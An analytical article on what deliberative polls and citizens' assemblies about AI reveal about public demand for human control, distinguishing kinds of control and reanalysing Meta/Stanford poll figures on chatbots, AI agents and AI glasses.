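# What citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls on AI show about the wish for human control

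## How public deliberation on AI works

Public deliberation on artificial intelligence brings together ordinary people, usually chosen to resemble a whole population, to learn about AI, debate it and give their views at the end. Companies and public bodies run these exercises to find out how people want AI used and governed. The exercises can also help show whether people become more or less convinced that humans should stay in charge after learning about AI and debating it.

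Ordinary opinion surveys are a poor guide here, because interviewers reach each person once and often ask about things that person has barely considered. Most people have little reason to study policy, which social scientists call "rational ignorance". Fishkin and Luskin (2005), in *Experimenting with a Democratic Ideal*, recall that the polling pioneer George Gallup hoped in 1939 that newspapers, radio and surveys together would recreate the New England town meeting on a national scale. Polling gave everyone an equal chance of being heard, but it didn't provide the discussion, and many of the answers it collected were what the political scientist Philip Converse later called "nonattitudes", opinions that people make up on the spot. This seems likely to happen often with AI. Even among people who volunteered for a weekend discussion of chatbots in October 2023, about four in ten had never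 used ChatGPT or anything like it.

### The forms and what each produces

In a deliberative poll, the organisers survey a representative sample, brief the participants, have them discuss the issues in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. Participants answer privately both times and don't draft a common statement, so the result is a set of before-and-after figures. James Fishkin, a political scientist now at Stanford University, proposed the method in 1988. *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, reports more than 150 such polls in over 50 countries and jurisdictions, all with Fishkin as director or academic adviser.

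In *From Clicks to Consensus*, Kyi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) describe how citizens' assemblies usually work. Organisers draw members by lot so that the group matches the wider population in traits such as gender, education and region. The members spend a long period learning about the issue and discussing it, then write joint recommendations to policymakers. Ancient Athens made decisions through citizens chosen by lot, and the idea has come back since the 2010s, most visibly in Ireland, where such bodies considered same-sex marriage and abortion. A citizens' jury is smaller and shorter, usually with 12 to 25 people who answer a set question.

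The third form, the collective constitution, is particular to AI. Members of the public write statements about how an AI model should behave and vote on one another's statements, and the organisers compile the popular ones into a list of principles. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project compiled one in 2023 from the votes of about 1,000 Americans.

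These products provide different kinds of evidence. Suppose 30% of participants see no need for a human to review some kind of automated decision. A deliberative poll would show that 30% in its figures. In an assembly, the same people may accept a sentence they half believe for the sake of agreement, and readers couldn't tell from the recommendations. But an assembly can explain under what conditions it wants human review and why, which a rating scale cannot capture. Voting on statements need not involve any discussion, so whether a collective constitution expresses more than first impressions depends on what the organisers add to the vote.

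The exercises on AI so far have varied a good deal in size and subject. Some concern AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Meta held one of these, the *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, with Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. Others cover AI as one item on a long agenda, as did the European Union panel described in The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*.

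| Year | Place | People | Form | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Brazil, Germany, Spain, United States | 1,545 | Deliberative poll | What principles should guide generative AI's engagement with users? |
| 2023 | United States | About 1,000 | Collective constitution | What rules should an AI chatbot follow? |
| 2025 | India, United States | 503 | Deliberative poll | How should AI agents be used, and where do users see the most value in them? |
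| c. 2026 | All 27 EU member states | About 150 | Citizens' assembly | How can the EU strengthen democratic life? (AI was one topic among several) |

In a deliberative poll in October 2024, Meta and the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab asked participants how AI agents should provide "proactive, personalized experiences" and how agents and users should interact (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, 2025). Another deliberative poll, in Taiwan, dealt with using AI to improve the integrity of information (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, *Artificial Intelligence Deliberative Experiments*).

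### One deliberative poll, step by step

The October 2023 forum on chatbots is a convenient example because *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports its numbers in detail. Meta chose the four countries and ran the forum with the Stanford lab and the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy.

YouGov, a polling firm, recruited participants during the first survey, in which it interviewed 16,344 adults and asked whether they would like to join a series of online discussions. Of these, 5,476 said they were interested. The organisers invited 3,974 of them to deliberate and set the other 1,502 aside as a comparison group, who would answer both surveys but not join the discussions. In total, 1,545 people deliberated, which is 39% of those invited and a little over 9% of those interviewed. YouGov's panels consist of people who have signed up to answer surveys,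 rather than the strictly random draw that Fishkin and Luskin had insisted on, so the firm weighted the answers by age, gender and education to match each country. Each country's participants met separately and in their own language, so the Stanford team treats the forum as four independent deliberations.

Participants considered 38 proposals about how chatbots should behave, for instance whether a chatbot built for amusement should favour edgy answers over predictable ones. They received briefing materials, also in video form, that set out arguments for and against each proposal and the trade-offs between them. An advisory committee checked the materials. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, the reviewers for the 2025 forum on agents were academics and organisations such as the Center for Democracy and Technology, and some of them also sat on the expert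 panels.

Over a weekend the participants then alternated between small groups and plenary sessions. In the classic version a trained moderator leads each group, encourages quiet people to speak, restrains talkative ones and makes sure that the group discusses every major argument. The 2023 forum used software instead. Stanford's online platform managed the queue of speakers on a video call, prompted people who had not spoken, stepped in when someone was uncivil and moved the group through the list of proposals. Organisers assign people to the groups at random, which Fishkin and Luskin consider very important because it makes participants argue with strangers. Once participants know that they will attend, they start discussing the topic with family and friends, but these are mostly people like themselves, and they tend to consult sources they already agree with.

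Towards the end of each session, the group agreed on questions for the experts, who came from competing camps. The questions were supposed to be debatable ones about a policy's costs or consequences, more than questions of fact with a single right answer. After the weekend everyone, including the comparison group, took the survey again.

The comparison group then does its work in a simple piece of arithmetic. Let P₁ and P₂ be the participants' average rating of a proposal before and after, and C₁ and C₂ the same for the comparison group. The estimated effect of deliberating is

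(P₂ − P₁) − (C₂ − C₁).

A German result shows why a comparison group is needed. The comparison group's average rating of the proposal that chatbots should be as humanlike as possible, even if the user is not informed, fell from 3.53 to 3.02, although its members had read no briefing and joined no discussion. The estimated effect of deliberation was −0.19, too small to distinguish from chance, which implies that the participants' own rating fell by roughly 0.7. Anyone who looked only at the participants would have attributed that whole fall to the weekend's deliberation, although most of it also occurred in the comparison group.

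By this measure, deliberation had a statistically significant effect on eleven proposals in Spain, eight in Germany, seven in Brazil and four in the United States. With 38 proposals and the usual 5% threshold, about two would appear significant by chance even if deliberation had no effect, so the American result is weak evidence. It is also a much smaller share than in earlier polls. Fishkin and Luskin reported in 2005 that well over half of the policy questions in their polls had shown significant net change, though a before-and-after change is easier to show than a change relative to a comparison group.

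### What the polls are meant to find out

Fishkin (2018) described the aim as giving citizens a chance to think difficult issues through in conditions that encourage informed discussion. Changing opinions was never his purpose in itself. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *America in One Room* says that the lab's poll on electoral reform was meant to find out what Americans would really think if they could weigh the options "under good conditions". The claim is that if the entire public, most of whom never attend, had the briefing, the arguments and the time, opinion would settle roughly where the poll found it.

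Fishkin and Luskin give five conditions for good deliberation. Discussion should be informed, with arguments based on reasonably accurate facts, and balanced, with each argument met by a contrary one. Participants should be conscientious, willing to talk and listen with civility. They should weigh arguments on their merits and not by who makes them (the "substantive" condition), and all points of view with a significant following should get attention (the "comprehensive" condition). Fishkin and Luskin concede that this list is fairly undemanding. It sets no standard for how well participants reason, and it doesn't require them to argue from principles that everybody could accept, as some philosophers of democracy would. Since a discussion can meet the conditions to varying degrees, researchers can improve it and observe how opinions respond.

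A considered judgment is the opinion a person holds after being informed and hearing opposing arguments, whether or not that opinion has changed. Unchanged opinions are easy to overlook because changes make the headlines. Chang and colleagues stress at the start of their results that participants who kept their initial view did so after hearing the counterarguments, and that the view deserves notice for that reason. If four-fifths of a group want a human to approve an AI agent's purchases both before and after a weekend of deliberation, that is a finding even though the share has not changed, because support for human control has withstood the objections.

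Idealized reflection is a hypothetical process in which a person judges with all the relevant information, sound reasoning, enough time and no distorting influence. Philosophers use the idea, in several rival versions, to separate what people happen to want from what they would want if they had thought it through properly. For AI, the question is whether people would still want humans in charge if they understood everything relevant, including how well the machines would do the job. A considered judgment falls far short of this. Participedia, an online encyclopedia of public participation, describes deliberative polls as showing opinion under "ideal conditions", but the phrase covers only fair background information, exposure to other citizens' opinions and a chance to question policymakers. A participant could have all of these and still be misinformed, tired or in a hurry.

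A deliberative poll improves several of the conditions under which people form opinions, which is the basic reason for treating its results as evidence of what they would think under ideal conditions. People end the weekend with more information and more opposing arguments than they began with. Fishkin and Luskin present their method as a move from thought experiments to real ones. They have in mind the "veil of ignorance", with which the philosopher John Rawls asked what principles people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. Such a thought experiment relies on contestable assumptions about how the imagined people reason, and a poll can replace those assumptions with the behaviour of actual people.

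Some evidence suggests that participants learn at these events. In a 1999 Australian poll on becoming a republic, the share of participants who understood how a president could be removed rose from 16% to 73%. Across the polls that Fishkin and Luskin reviewed, the participants who knew the most at the end accounted for a disproportionate part of the net change in opinion. Participants' policy views also tended to fit their own values and factual beliefs better afterwards. These results are more likely if participants were thinking than if they were drifting with the group.

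In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) propose using deliberative polls as a standard for judging other influences on opinion. They had 4,088 Americans talk with one of six AI models, most of them about policy proposals from earlier polls, and found that on average opinions moved the same way as they had in the polls. They argue that the polls are a suitable standard because the procedure favours no side in advance, participants learn something, and people who change their minds do so mainly for reasons they recognise as their own. But they do not claim that the polls are ideal. They grant that somebody has to choose what goes into the briefing and that no one does so from a neutral standpoint. They also allow that a conversation with an AI model might move a person the opposite way from a poll and be the better influence. In their data, the spread of opinion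 narrowed in the polls but widened slightly after the conversations with the models.

Inferring what people would want after idealized reflection from their considered judgment is therefore an extrapolation. It assumes that conditions even better than those of a deliberative weekend would not reverse the direction in which opinion moved, or its failure to move. This is a reasonable first guess when participants have the main facts and arguments by the end of the weekend. It is weaker when nobody yet knows the most important ones, which may well be the usual case with AI. For example, a participant who learns that a system makes errors might come to want a person in the loop, then find after a year of further study that the person makes more errors than the system.

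## Four meanings of human control, and what would test each

Almost anybody can agree that humans should stay in control of AI, partly because the statement doesn't specify what humans would control. One person may want to approve an AI agent's purchases, while another wants parliament to decide which AI systems companies may build. Either may have no view on who should direct civilisation in the distant future.

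### What people may want to control

User control is a person's power to direct, approve or stop what an AI product does on their behalf. An agent that books a flight without asking reduces this control. An assistant that misunderstands its user also reduces it, but less visibly. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), a paper on aligning AI and institutions with human values, warns that assistants involved in people's daily decisions may erode their autonomy by misreading what they value or subtly manipulating them. An approval button is therefore not enough for user control, because a user has little control if the assistant can talk them into approving whatever it proposes.

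Human decision in individual cases means that a person must make, or be able to review, a decision about someone, such as a diagnosis, a hiring choice or a benefit award. The control usually belongs to a doctor, recruiter or official, not to the person affected. *AI, Pluralism, and (Social) Compensation* (2024) gives the example of an AI system that makes recommendations in court while its human collaborator has the final say. A biased collaborator may hurt the defendant, though the paper adds that many AI systems are at least as biased as people.

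Political control of AI is the power of citizens and their institutions to decide how AI is developed and used. *Automatic Authorities* (2024) holds that the right people should exercise power, for the right purposes and in the right way. *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024) says those people get their authority from the community subject to the power. On this view, a company could write excellent rules for its AI and still lack the authority to impose them. Consulting people doesn't give them political control either. *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle* points out that a benevolent monarch might consider his subjects' interests, and even allow them advocates, without giving them any power over his decisions. People who take part in a company's deliberative poll seem to be in the same position if the company decides for itself what to do with the results.

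Self-authorship means that humanity directs its own long-run future, which is valued for its own sake as well as for the results. The term comes from the ethics of individual lives. In *The Possibility of Democratic Autonomy*, Lovett and Zuehl follow the philosopher Joseph Raz in calling a life self-authored if the person's own choices shape a significant part of it. The choices have to cause the outcome, so someone who gets a partner by lottery hasn't authored that outcome, even if they are delighted with it.

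For humanity as a whole, *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes control as the collective capacity to "set and reset goals" that determine which future people live in. Resetting matters because a generation that permanently fixed even a good course would leave its descendants nothing to decide. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how people could lose this capacity while remaining numerous and prosperous. The first paper also notes that humanity has no central authority or explicit objectives, and that its goals emerge from culture, markets and competing ideas. So this capacity is probably a matter of degree, and humanity may not have much of it now.

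### Wanting one without another

Someone may accept an automated diagnosis because the software is more accurate than the local specialist, and still insist that parliament decide where hospitals may use such systems. This person wants political control but doesn't need a human to decide each case. Another person might let an agent run their shopping and calendar without approving anything, yet want a human official to decide their benefit claim.

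People could also want user control without political control. A reader commenting on a newsletter by Forethought, a research organisation, thought it plausible that people could live freer lives under a benevolent emperor than they do today. Someone could also want self-authorship without political control, since a person may want humans to steer the long-run future but be content for a small council of scientists to do it. A finding that 80% of participants want to approve their agent's purchases is therefore not direct evidence about any of the other three kinds of control.

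### Protection, or control for its own sake

People may want each kind of control for protective reasons, because it guards against error or abuse, or for final reasons, because they value it in itself and would miss it even if nothing went wrong. The definition of self-authorship includes a final reason, so someone who wants humans to steer the future only because machines might do it badly doesn't want self-authorship.

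The philosopher T. M. Scanlon draws a similar distinction in his 1986 lectures *The Significance of Choice*. He usually wants to order his own food because he will then probably get what he likes. This reason depends on how well he chooses and how reliable the alternatives are, so in an exotic restaurant he may do better if a knowledgeable friend orders. But he wants to pick his wife's anniversary present himself, although she would make a better choice, because the gift should reflect his own feelings and thought. He calls the value of choosing "predictive" in the first case and "demonstrative" in the second.

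The protective case is strong at the scale of a society. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that states serve people largely because they depend on people. Even a totalitarian government needs people to staff its security apparatus, and officials everywhere use some discretion in applying the law. If AI took over these jobs, governments would have less reason to care what people want.

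Experimental evidence suggests that people also value control beyond what it earns them. *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (2020) reports experiments in France and Japan that extend a design from Bartling, Fehr and Herz's *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2014), in which a participant either keeps the right to make a decision or delegates it to somebody else. Participants in both countries placed a significant intrinsic value on keeping it. The experimenters tested three motives: independence from other people's decisions, power over others, and self-reliance, meaning the wish to carry out one's own decision. Only self-reliance had a significant effect. It is hard to know what this implies for humanity's future, where no individual carries out their own decision, just as no ordinary voter does.

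Lovett and Zuehl think that voters can nonetheless be joint authors, if policy expresses intentions that citizens share. To show that joint authorship has value apart from its effects, they imagine a reliable deity that creates an algorithm for making perfectly just laws. They grant that an unjust society would have strong reasons to replace its legislature with the algorithm, but think it would still lose something important. The loss can't be equality, since everyone would be equally powerless. They argue that the problem can't be coercion either, because only agents coerce and an algorithm is not an agent. This second argument is less convincing for an advanced AI system, which might be an agent.

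Stilz (2015), in *Decolonization and Self-Determination*, takes a less fanciful case from history and asks what would be wrong with a colonial regime that did protect its subjects' basic rights. She expects most people to object to it anyway, because citizens want to be "makers" of their institutions and not merely "takers". A reader might object for a different reason, that one people would be ruling over another, which does not apply to the algorithm. Stilz accepts that someone who judges governments only by results may see nothing wrong with benevolent colonial rule. Sætra (2020), in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, starts from the idea that AI already outperforms people at some tasks that require strategic reasoning and analysing vast amounts of data, and that few human activities fit this description better than politics.

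### The reliable steward

A test case can help separate the two motives. Suppose an AI steward could manage humanity's long-run affairs, everyone knew it was reliable and well-meaning, and people could still refuse it. They would have no protective reason to refuse, so anyone who did would need some other reason.

Some simple arithmetic shows why answers about unreliable AI cannot do this. Let B be the benefit a person expects from handing over control, L the loss they expect from error or abuse, and V the value they place on human control for all other reasons. They refuse if

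L + V > B.

If B is 10 and L is 15, the person refuses even if V is zero, so someone who cares deeply about self-authorship and someone who has never thought about it will give the same answer. With the steward, L is zero, so only a person whose V exceeds 10 refuses.

V may include more than self-authorship. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), Mill granted for the sake of argument that a despot could govern well in every respect. He still rejected despotism, because people with no say in their common affairs would become passive and stunted in intelligence and morals. He was worried about consequences, but not about the ruler's mistakes. Someone could refuse the AI steward for the same reason. Others might refuse out of pride. Scanlon would sometimes rather order his own dinner than be seen to need help, and he calls this the "symbolic" value of choice.

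Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, also objects that even a friendly superintelligence would dominate humanity. He relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that one party dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, even if it never does. Sparrow compares humanity's position to that of pets, which are still pets even if their owners are kind. He admits that an AI guaranteed never to want to harm people pushes the theory to its limits. But Pettit also holds that power is compatible with freedom if the people subject to it can effectively contest it, so much of this objection disappears if people can dismiss the steward later.

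A test should therefore specify whether people can refuse only at the start or at any time. Someone who turns down a permanent steward may just not want to be at its mercy. Also turning down a steward they could dismiss next year is better evidence that they value self-authorship. Acceptance is more informative when the steward is permanent, because a person who accepts a dismissible one has kept humanity's power to change course.

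A person can also accept the steward and still value self-authorship for its own sake. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) argues that no reward can adequately compensate for the loss of autonomy, but few people may agree. Someone could regret the loss and still think ending cancer was worth it. So a survey should ask both what people would choose and whether they think anything valuable would be lost.

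### Three survey questions

The following questions run from weak to strong as tests of self-authorship.

1. Should humans, and not AI, decide humanity's long-run future?
2. Suppose independent tests showed that an AI system made fewer mistakes than human governments in planning for the long run. Should humans still make the final decisions?
3. Suppose everybody knew an AI steward to be reliable and well-meaning. People would be at least as healthy, prosperous and free in their private lives as under human government, and could dismiss the steward by majority vote. Would you accept it or refuse it? Whichever you choose, would humanity lose anything that matters?

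A "yes" to question 1 is easy to give and could reflect fear of errors, distrust of AI companies or attachment to self-authorship. Question 2 addresses mistakes but not motives, because a system might plan very accurately for its owner's benefit. Question 3 rules out both concerns, reduces the fear of domination and asks about loss separately from choice. Acceptance would be more informative in a version where the steward is permanent.

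Even question 3 works only if people can take the premise seriously. Lovett and Zuehl report that some philosophers find their algorithm too fantastic to judge with confidence, and a survey respondent with half a minute to answer is not much better placed. The interviewer should ask whether the respondent imagined a reliable steward and why they gave their answer. Asking why could also bring out Mill's worry or Scanlon's pride. Deliberation should help, since a group has time to notice when someone is arguing against an AI that makes mistakes instead of the reliable one in the question.

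### What a change of opinion could mean

After deliberation, participants may demand human control more strongly, less strongly, or as strongly as before, or they may make the demand conditional on safeguards.

If the demand strengthens, the most obvious explanation is that people found better reasons for control once they understood the subject. Lovett and Zuehl give a reason to expect this. They hold that self-government requires some knowledge and rationality, so citizens who have just acquired more of both would have more to gain from a say. Another explanation is that the briefing dwelt on AI's failures and raised L without changing V. The increase may also come from a drop in no-opinion answers ("don't know" or blank). Suppose 60% want human control at first, 20% don't and 20% have no opinion. If the share with no opinion falls to 4% and the newly decided split three to one like the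 others, support rises to 72%, although the ratio among people with an opinion hasn't changed.

If people demand less control after deliberating, this suggests they had wanted it because of fears that the information eased. It need not mean that they care less about control itself. Take a person who puts the benefit of AI (B) at 10 and the value of control itself (V) at 5. If the harm they expect from AI (L) falls from 15 to 4 over the weekend, they go from refusing AI to accepting it, even though they value control as much as before. The demand may also have weakened because the organisers chose enthusiastic experts or a one-sided briefing, which is a natural suspicion when an AI company pays for the event.

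If support for human control doesn't change during deliberation, it would probably persist after more reflection too, unless the discussion was too short or shallow to change anyone's mind. Average support may also stay the same because it started too high to rise much, or because equal numbers of participants moved in opposite directions. Researchers can check for the last possibility by tracking individual participants instead of averages.

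Conditional demands may indicate protective reasons if the conditions are accuracy tests or insurance, since people are then offering to give up some control in return for assurance. If people ask for a right of appeal to a human official, or for parliament to have the power to withdraw the system, they are keeping human control but moving it elsewhere. In a citizens' assembly, the conditions may also be a compromise between supporters and opponents who haven't changed their minds.

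Organisers could learn more about motives by asking in both surveys how reliable participants think AI is. If participants come to trust AI more but still want human control just as much, protective reasons probably don't explain the whole demand. If the demand falls as trust rises, protection was probably a large part of the reason for it.

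## Control over one's own AI products and agents

The deliberative polls that the Stanford lab ran with Meta and other companies provide some of the most detailed before-and-after figures on the wish for human control. They covered chatbots, agents and, in November 2025, AI glasses. Participants mostly judged user control, such as whether a product may act without asking and what it may remember about its user.

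### Chatbots and agents, 2023 and 2024

The 1,545 people who discussed chatbots in 2023 became more critical of them in some respects. Chang and colleagues asked whether participants agreed with various general claims. Across the four countries, agreement rose most for the claim that chatbots reproduce the biases in their training data. It rose by more than 11 points in Spain and the United States, but by only 3.9 in Germany and 2.9 in Brazil. In Germany, agreement rose most for the claim that chatbots need users' personal information and therefore raise concerns about data security.

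Participants also came to see more advantages. More agreed that chatbots save companies time by automating tasks, though the rise was 9.8 points in Spain and only 0.3 in Brazil. Fewer thought that students would lose the ability to think critically, although Americans' views on this barely changed. People who had never used a chatbot were generally more cautious than those who had, but the two groups' views mostly grew closer over the weekend.

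Control became a more practical matter in 2024, because an agent that misjudges what its user wants can act on the mistake. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025), nearly 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey took part in the forum. They considered nineteen proposals, some about whether an agent should remember its user's past behaviour and preferences. CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a summary from the Stanford centre that houses the lab, says that participants preferred making an active choice about this to having agents that remember by default or ask only once. This is understandable, since someone who consents once can't foresee everything the agent will later remember.

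Participants also wanted agents to ask clarifying questions before producing anything, and to be open about the tasks they complete. After deliberating, fewer people agreed that more proactive agents are intrusive, but participants were uncomfortable with agents completing tasks on their own in ways they couldn't see. CDDRL describes the public as positive about agents but still wanting control over its interactions with them. It doesn't say whether deliberation strengthened the wish for control. The polls on AI glasses provide better evidence on that.

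### AI glasses in the United States

AI glasses are spectacles with a camera and a built-in AI assistant. They are a useful test case because they can observe everything the wearer sees, so somebody has to settle when they process the scene and when they record it. Participants rated three possible arrangements on a scale from 0 to 10:

- Autonomous capture: the glasses always process the surroundings and decide for themselves when to capture something.
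- Capture with permission: the glasses work out what to capture, but interrupt the wearer to ask first.
- User-directed capture: the wearer controls when the AI processes the surroundings, and it captures only what the wearer tells it to.

With autonomous capture, the wearer has no say at the moment of recording. A permission request lets them refuse, and user-directed capture also lets them start the recording themselves.

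The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab found that support for user-directed capture rose from 72.5% to 85.5% among the 319 American participants. Support for capture with permission rose from 41.3% to 46.0%. Support for autonomous capture fell from 18.2% to 16.0%, while opposition to it rose from 54.7% to 72.7%, so most of the new opponents must have come from people who had been in the middle or had no opinion.

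The lab then asked about the same arrangements ten years from now, when many people would be wearing AI glasses, and found the same pattern. Support for user-directed capture rose from 74.1% to 82.6%, and opposition to autonomous capture rose from 60.0% to 71.2%. This suggests that participants weren't simply reacting to an unfamiliar gadget. But the lab described the future glasses only as common, not as reliable, so the results can't show what people would want from a device that no longer made mistakes.

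Many participants disliked autonomous capture because they thought constant processing would invade the privacy of bystanders who might not want to be recorded. This is a good reason to oppose glasses that record on their own, but a weaker reason to give the wearer control, since a wearer can also record people who don't want to be recorded. Participants also worried that the glasses might capture sensitive information about the wearer or that the data could leak. When discussing the ten-year scenario, some added that people might lose critical thinking skills and personal autonomy.

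Before the weekend, city dwellers were the most open to autonomous capture, with an average rating of 3.92, compared with 3.06 in the suburbs and 1.95 in rural areas. Afterwards, the lab no longer found a significant difference between these groups. Opposition therefore also seems to have grown among people who were not already suspicious of the technology.

### Correcting for people without an opinion

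The American percentages partly reflect a fall in no-opinion answers. Before the discussions, 10.0% of participants had no opinion on user-directed capture, and afterwards only 1.9% did. A simple correction is to leave these answers out and calculate

support among people with an opinion = support ÷ (100% − share with no opinion).

This gives 72.5 ÷ 90.0, or 80.6%, before deliberation and 85.5 ÷ 98.1, or 87.2%, afterwards. The gain is 6.6 points, about half of the 13 points in the headline figures. The table shows the same correction for the other answers, along with participants' average rating of each proposal.

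| Americans' answers | All participants | People with an opinion | Average rating of the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support user-directed capture | 72.5% → 85.5% | 80.6% → 87.2% | 7.95 → 8.59 |
| Support capture with permission | 41.3% → 46.0% | 48.5% → 48.1% | 5.57 → 5.61 |
| Oppose autonomous capture | 54.7% → 72.7% | 63.1% → 75.7% | 3.12 → 2.35 |
| Support user-directed capture, in ten years | 74.1% → 82.6% | 81.6% → 84.4% | 8.00 → 8.50 |
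| Support capture with permission, in ten years | 46.9% → 40.5% | 53.0% → 43.0% | 5.60 → 5.17 |
| Oppose autonomous capture, in ten years | 60.0% → 71.2% | 67.6% → 74.4% | 3.04 → 2.43 |

The correction assumes that people without an opinion would have divided in the same way as everyone else, which may be wrong. Perhaps they had no leaning and the arguments for control persuaded them, in which case the correction hides a real effect of deliberation. Still, only 10.0% had no opinion at the start, so even if all of them became supporters, at least 3 of the 13 points must have come from people who had opposed user-directed capture or been in the middle. Opposition also fell from 8.5% to 3.4%. Undecided people who form an opinion can't reduce the opposition, so some people almost certainly changed sides.

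Average ratings also rose, which a fall in "don't know" answers wouldn't automatically cause, because those answers aren't included in the average. The mean for user-directed capture rose by 0.645 points, a change that large would occur less than once in a thousand such samples if opinion hadn't moved. In the ten-year scenario, the corrected share of supporters rose by less than 3 percentage points while the mean rating rose by half a point, so some people who already supported user-directed capture probably came to support it more strongly.

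Counting only people with an opinion removes the gain in support for capture with permission. Just under half of them supported it both before and after deliberation, and the average rating hardly moved. In the ten-year scenario, the same correction makes the drop in support larger, 10 points instead of about 6, because the share with no opinion also fell. The fall in the average rating was small enough that it could be chance (P = 0.08), so this result is tentative.

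The rise in opposition to autonomous capture holds up best when only people with an opinion are counted, at 12.6 points instead of the original 18. Deliberation seems to have done more to turn Americans against glasses that act alone than to persuade them to give every command themselves. However, all these figures are changes among participants only. They don't subtract a comparison group's changes, as Stanford did for the 2023 chatbot poll.

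### The same questions in India

In the poll of 261 Indians, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) found that support for user-directed capture was 81.0% before deliberation and 81.2% afterwards. Few participants gave no opinion, so correcting for those answers changes little, and if anything support fell slightly among people with an opinion. By this measure alone, deliberation strengthened the demand for user control in the United States but not in India.

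But Indian participants changed their minds about autonomous capture more than Americans did. Support fell from 52.5% to 39.4%, opposition rose from 30.1% to 51.8%, and the average rating fell by 1.27 points, compared with 0.76 in the United States. (The text of Stanford's report gives the final support figure as 29.4%, but the percentages in its table add up to 100 only with 39.4%.) In the ten-year scenario, support for autonomous capture fell from 53.5% to 42.2%, while support for user-directed capture again stayed just under 80%.

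Before deliberation, 81.0% of the Indian participants supported user-directed capture and 52.5% supported autonomous capture, so at least a third supported both. The two proposals are incompatible, since glasses can't record on their own initiative and also only on command. But participants rated each proposal separately, and some may have meant only that either would be acceptable. Others may have tended to agree with whatever the survey proposed. After deliberation, the minimum share supporting both fell to about a fifth. The true share could be larger at both times, but the fall in support for autonomous capture would make sense if people had noticed the conflict and dropped the proposal they cared about less.

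Ratings on a scale therefore show what people will tolerate better than what they would choose. Also asking participants to pick just one of the three arrangements would have been useful. Without that question, the best sign that Indian participants came to want more control is that fewer of them found a lack of control acceptable.

In India, education made a difference to only one proposal, user-directed capture. After deliberation, people with a post-secondary qualification below a bachelor's degree rated it 9.59 on average, graduates 8.15, and those who hadn't finished upper secondary school 7.36, which is still clearly favourable. Enthusiasm for controlling one's glasses therefore doesn't seem to be limited to the highly educated.

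### Who should set the rules for using the glasses

Both polls also asked who should decide how people may use AI glasses: the wearers themselves, companies, governments or the AI assistant on the glasses. For workplaces and schools, participants could also choose the institution.

Few Americans supported the assistant in any setting, before or after deliberation. Support went from 21.5% to 19.6% for public places, from 16.0% to 18.7% for workplaces and schools, and from 15.5% to 16.0% for private settings. For a future where AI glasses were common, it rose from 14.6% to 19.7%, but the average rating barely changed. None of the four changes in average rating was statistically significant.

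In India, support for letting the assistant decide in public fell from 62.4% to 50.0%, and this time the average rating clearly fell too, by more than a point. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab says that participants "rejected" handing decisions to the assistant, which is too strong when half of them still accepted it for public places. Support was lower for private settings, ending at 41.5%. During the discussions, many Indian participants liked the idea that an assistant could use maps to tell whether its wearer was in a place where recording was allowed, such as a government building. They may have had in mind an assistant that applies rules made by people, a more modest role than the proposal's wording implied.

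Participants wanted control over their own glasses, but support for having no rules in public fell after deliberation, from 35.8% to 24.3% in the United States and from 42.2% to 37.0% in India. Most Americans wanted wearers to decide for themselves in public (67.9% after deliberation) and in private (83.5%), but 80.4% wanted workplaces and schools to decide on their own premises, up from 62.7%. In India, slightly more participants wanted governments to decide for public places (74.1%) than wanted individuals to (71.4%). The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Deliberative Democracy Lab Releases Findings on Public Attitudes Toward AI Wearables* presents the government's role in public places as the main difference between the two countries. American participants distrusted their government's motives and competence, while many Indians pointed to their government's authority over public affairs.

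Some participants argued that wearers should decide how to use their glasses because wearers are to blame if they misuse them. This reason for user control doesn't depend on how well the assistant would choose, but it might no longer hold if companies became liable for what their assistants do. Others thought people would use the glasses as they wanted whatever the rules said. A vote for letting individuals decide could therefore reflect either resignation or a belief in personal autonomy.

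### Where people accepted more autonomy

The glasses polls give a rough estimate of how much a single safeguard can raise support. In both autonomous capture and capture with permission, the AI works out what is worth recording, and the main difference is that in the second case it has to ask. After deliberation, 16.0% of Americans supported autonomous capture and 46.0% supported capture with permission, a difference of 30 points. In India the figures were 39.4% and 76.1%, a difference of about 37 points. The comparison is imperfect because the autonomous version also said that the glasses would always be processing the surroundings, which some people may have objected to.

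Among Indians, user-directed capture was only 5 points more popular than capture that the AI proposed and the user approved, but among Americans the gap was almost 40 points. An approval button would satisfy most of the Indian participants and fewer than half of the American ones. It is unclear why Americans were less supportive. They may have wanted to start each capture themselves as well as have a veto, or they may have disliked frequent requests from glasses that "interrupt my experience", as the proposal put it, without minding the AI's judgment.

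Participants were willing to let AI glasses act without permission in some situations where asking for it would burden the wearer much more than usual. They liked the idea of glasses that turn themselves on to record an emergency, when the wearer may be unable to give a command. They also supported autonomous processing for people with disabilities, for instance to read text aloud to someone with poor sight, because having to approve each step would defeat the purpose.

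In the ten-year scenario, many participants expected the technology to be good enough to manage more by itself, often on the condition that users would have settings, as on a phone or computer. A person who sets their glasses to record only in emergencies is still exercising control, even though recording starts automatically. But this optimism hardly affected the ratings. After deliberation, support for autonomous capture in the United States was 16.2% in the ten-year scenario and 16.0% for the present. In India, it was 42.2% in the ten-year scenario and 39.4% for the present. Under the proposal, the glasses would act "without my involvement", which seems to leave little room for settings.

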